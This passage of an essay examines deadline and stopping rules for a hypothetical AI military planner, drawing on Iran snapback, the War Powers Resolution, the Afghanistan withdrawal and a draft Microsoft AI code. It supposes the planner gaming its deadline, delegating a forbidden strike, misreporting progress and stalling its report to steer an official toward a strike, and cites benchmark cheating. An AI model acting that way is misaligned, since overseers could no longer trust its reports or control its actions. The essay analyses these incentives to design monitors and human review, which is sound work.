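Microsoft proposed a general version of the stopping rule in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models, published on 14 September 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the models must stay within the bounds their operators set and may not expand their goals. Any AI agents they delegate work to must accept limits at least as strict. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and once this is met, a model can't continue or restart without new authorisation. A model must also fail its task if succeeding would meaningfully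 violate the code.

A planner that followed this code would not change its stored deadline from 1 June to 1 July or pass a forbidden strike to another agent. On 1 June it would report that the garrison was still there and accept the failure. The code would help less on 31 May. If the operator had authorised conventional strikes in advance, and the code's ban on assisting mass harm didn't cover them, the planner would be allowed to strike that day. Forbidding the planner to get around its rules can't correct an objective that makes a permitted strike attractive just before the deadline.

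Nobody knows yet how well models will follow Microsoft's draft code of conduct. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft isn't using the draft in training and plans a revised version late in 2026 to guide its models from 2027. The draft doesn't replace safety, legal or governance processes, according to a passage quoted by Tilo (2026) in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*. On the large programming tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and call a human reduced its cheating far more than strict instructions did, so a planner probably needs an acceptable way to fail as well as an order to do so.

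### A default that punishes: snapback

The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement included an automatic punishment. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, lifted earlier United Nations sanctions but let any party to it complain that Iran was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes this "snapback" as a mechanism "that cannot be blocked." Russia and China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but here a veto could only block the vote to keep sanctions off.

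Britain, France and Germany, known together as the E3, triggered the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They faced a deadline of their own, because their power to do so was due to expire on 18 October. L'Orient Today reported that they offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and held talks with the United States. The E3's statement, published by the German Mission to the UN, called these requests "fair and realistic" and said the offer would stay open during the 30 days.

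Iran refused to treat these as conditions for more time. Its ambassador told reporters that they "should be the outcome of negotiations, not the starting point", according to The Jerusalem Post, and asked for a short extension with no conditions. In September, Iran reached an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. But Security Council Report (2025) notes that the agreement gave Iran no dates to meet, and that nobody could have verified its implementation before the 30 days were up.

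On 19 September, a resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted received four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). At a later meeting, Pakistan argued that "buying more time" was essential to any progress (meeting record, UN Press). The sanctions returned at the end of the month, and Iran moved to suspend its new agreement with the inspectors.

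The automatic default worked as its designers intended, yet the E3 got neither compliance nor better inspections. The E3 believed Iran never meant to cooperate, and they may have been right. The extension was also hard to earn, partly because its conditions came close to the substance of the dispute. A government can readmit inspectors early as a sign of progress, but settling what happens to the uranium was much of the purpose of the talks. And if verification takes longer than the time allowed, a rule that counts only verified progress will reject real progress as well as false claims of it. A provisional extension just long enough for the inspectors to check would help, although it would also reward a last-minute promise.

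### A default that stops: the War Powers Resolution

The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 uses the opposite default. A president who sends forces into hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours and end the operation after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) notes that the limit can extend to 90 days, but only so that the forces can withdraw safely.

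The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which put the 60-day limit at 1 May, according to CBS News. Congress had not authorised the war by then, but a ceasefire had been in place since 7 April. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "the 60-day clock pauses or stops" during a ceasefire, PBS reported. Trump then wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated". Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) describes this as effectively resetting the clock.

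The ceasefire came 36 days after the notification. If it paused the 60-day clock, 24 days remained when fighting resumed in the summer. If it ended one set of hostilities and the summer fighting began another, the clock reset to 60 days.

Many lawyers rejected both versions. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* argues that the 60-day limit still applied, and a legal expert cited by Brookings found the administration's argument implausible. Democrats in Congress pointed out that the US Navy was still blockading Iran. NOTUS noted that Trump's letter did not mention withdrawing any forces. The administration's best evidence was that neither side had fired on the other since 7 April, but a blockade is itself a use of force, and the United States was using this one to put pressure on Iran.

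The Obama administration had made a similar argument in 2011, when it continued air operations in Libya beyond 60 days on the grounds that they didn't amount to "hostilities". In both cases, the default was clear on paper, but the president whom the limit was supposed to restrain also decided whether its condition held, because his administration could interpret the word it depended on.

For the same reason, the pseudocode above lets a monitor decide when the clock pauses. It also counts the days one at a time, so that a pause can never reset the clock.

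### A date or conditions: Afghanistan

On 29 February 2020, the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar. The United States would cut its forces to 8,600 within 135 days and withdraw the rest within 14 months, by 1 May 2021. In return, the Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and other groups from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States, and to start talks with other Afghans. The United States relied mainly on its troops to hold the Taliban to those promises, and the Taliban knew from the agreement when the troops would be gone. The published text linked the withdrawal to the Taliban's conduct but named no outside body to judge that conduct.

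In February 2021, the Afghanistan Study Group, a panel that Congress had created, urged President Biden to extend the deadline and make the withdrawal depend on progress toward peace. Biden rejected conditions in April, arguing that troops who waited for ideal conditions would never leave. He postponed the final date to 11 September and later brought it forward to 31 August, without attaching conditions to either. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, and the last American troops left on 30 August.

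General Kenneth McKenzie, who had commanded American forces in the region, later told Congress that setting a date had badly damaged the morale of the Afghan government and army. The Taliban's position fits the bargaining models described earlier, in which a side that can outlast the other's deadline has little reason to concede.

But the first Trump administration had already tried this. From August 2017, its stated policy was that conditions, not timetables, would decide when American troops left Afghanistan, and two and a half years later the Taliban were still fighting. After the Doha agreement, the Taliban stopped attacking American troops but threatened to start again if the troops stayed past 1 May. A conditional extension might have produced a settlement or more war. Biden's objection is fair against any rule with conditions but no time limit, since the target can keep the other side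 waiting by never meeting the conditions.

### Who decides whether there has been progress?

A target that can gain time by making progress has a reason to fake progress, or to make as little as the rule allows. If each five-day extension required only 100 departures, the garrison of 4,000 could gain 200 days by sending home 20 soldiers a day, unless extensions were limited. The rule above requires 800 departures, a little below what the garrison can manage in five days. The garrison can therefore gain at most 25 days, and by then all its soldiers will have left. The rule also subtracts arrivals, because otherwise the same soldiers could leave by the north road and come back by the south.

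Repeated checks help only if the same trick is unlikely to fool all of them. Suppose half of the garrisons that start moving intend to leave. A sincere garrison passes a check 90 percent of the time, and a stalling one passes 30 percent of the time. Passing one check raises the probability that a garrison is sincere to 75 percent, and passing a second, independent check raises it to 90 percent. But a garrison that fooled a count of trucks once will probably fool it again, so the second check should measure something else, such as how much food the base is ordering.

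The planner also has reasons to misreport. On the last turn of the strike-or-pressure example, its position is worth 20 with no extension and 54 with a guaranteed one, so it can gain 34 points by reporting progress that hasn't happened. Some people might be glad of the lie because it gives pressure more time to work, but the government would be basing its decisions on a false report.

A small change to the objective reverses the incentive. Suppose each turn of pressure carries a penalty of 7, and the planner may not strike during an extension. If it admits that the garrison has made progress, it has to keep up the pressure for the last turn and five more, which is worth about 14. If it denies the progress, it can strike at once, which is worth 20. Both figures assume that pressure still works 10 percent of the time. The same planner would therefore exaggerate progress under one objective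 and hide it under the other, so its operators could not correct its reports by assuming they are always biased in the same direction.

So neither the planner nor the target should verify the conditions. An outside monitor should count the soldiers using its own sources and report directly to the official, not through the planner's summary. Microsoft's draft code would help a little because, as Hennis explains, it forbids models from hiding information from human auditors or obscuring the record of their actions. Governments have used outside inspectors for this kind of work for decades, and the usual difficulty is getting access, which the target controls.

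The monitor must also be able to report "unknown", and the rule has to specify what happens then. If "unknown" is treated as progress, the garrison can gain time by keeping inspectors out, but if it is treated as defiance, people could be killed because bad weather prevented a count. Under the rule above, an unknown count neither extends the deadline nor triggers a strike, and the decision goes to the official.

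### Does the official really decide?

Returning the decision to a human is the most attractive default, provided the human can do more than approve what the planner has prepared. That depends largely on when the human is asked. Suppose the planner can carry out a strike within an hour, while warning civilians takes three days and arranging an extension with the garrison takes five. An official who hears about the problem on the last evening can choose only between a strike without warning and doing nothing. The rule therefore sends the options five days before the deadline.

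A planner that benefits when the official approves a strike also benefits from asking late or describing the other options as already lost. It could do this without lying, for example by spending four days refining its analysis, which would look like diligence. The official should therefore get the monitor's report and a fixed list of options on a set day, whether or not the planner has finished its recommendation.

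The number of decisions also affects how carefully each one is reviewed. In the war with Iran, American forces reached a rate of 340 targets a day. At that rate, one person working around the clock would have had about four minutes to approve each target. Many people shared that work, and a decision to bomb a garrison at the end of a long campaign would presumably get more attention. But an official who has approved the planner's last fifty recommendations may not examine the next one closely.

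Operators could test officials during exercises by giving them some recommendations with serious errors, such as a strike on a garrison that the monitor shows is leaving, and counting how many they refuse. Officials who approve nearly all of them aren't much of a safeguard. The rule should also treat silence as refusal, because an official who is asleep, ill or cut off from communications hasn't agreed to anything.

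### The case for automatic consequences

A serious objection to this caution is that some threats work only because nobody can stop them. Snapback is the best example. If the Council had needed to vote for new sanctions in 2025, Russia could have vetoed them, and Iran would have known that from the start. Schelling's army burned its bridge so that its enemy could not hope it would retreat. A threat is similarly weaker when an official can always grant more time, because the target may hope to persuade, frighten or outlast that official.

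The objection is right about some cases, but the occupier in the earlier example doesn't need certainty. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the official would order a strike after defiance, and no chance after a withdrawal, that 30-point difference exceeds its 20-point threshold, so it leaves even though a human will decide whether to strike. Automatic consequences become necessary when the occupier's estimate falls below 20 percent, perhaps because it has watched several earlier deadlines pass without enforcement.

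Even then, the automatic consequence doesn't have to be a strike. The occupier loses 10 by leaving, so a sanction certain to make it lose 12 by staying would be enough to make it leave. Sanctions harm people too, but a government that imposes them by mistake can at least lift them, so it makes sense to automate them before anything that kills people immediately.

Automatic penalties have to be easy to lift, though, and those imposed by snapback were not. Once the UN sanctions had returned, removing them required a new Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran therefore had little reason to think that complying in October would bring relief. The same would be true of a garrison under an automatic blockade that only a divided cabinet could lift. A penalty that begins automatically should also end automatically, as soon as the monitor confirms that the garrison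 has gone.
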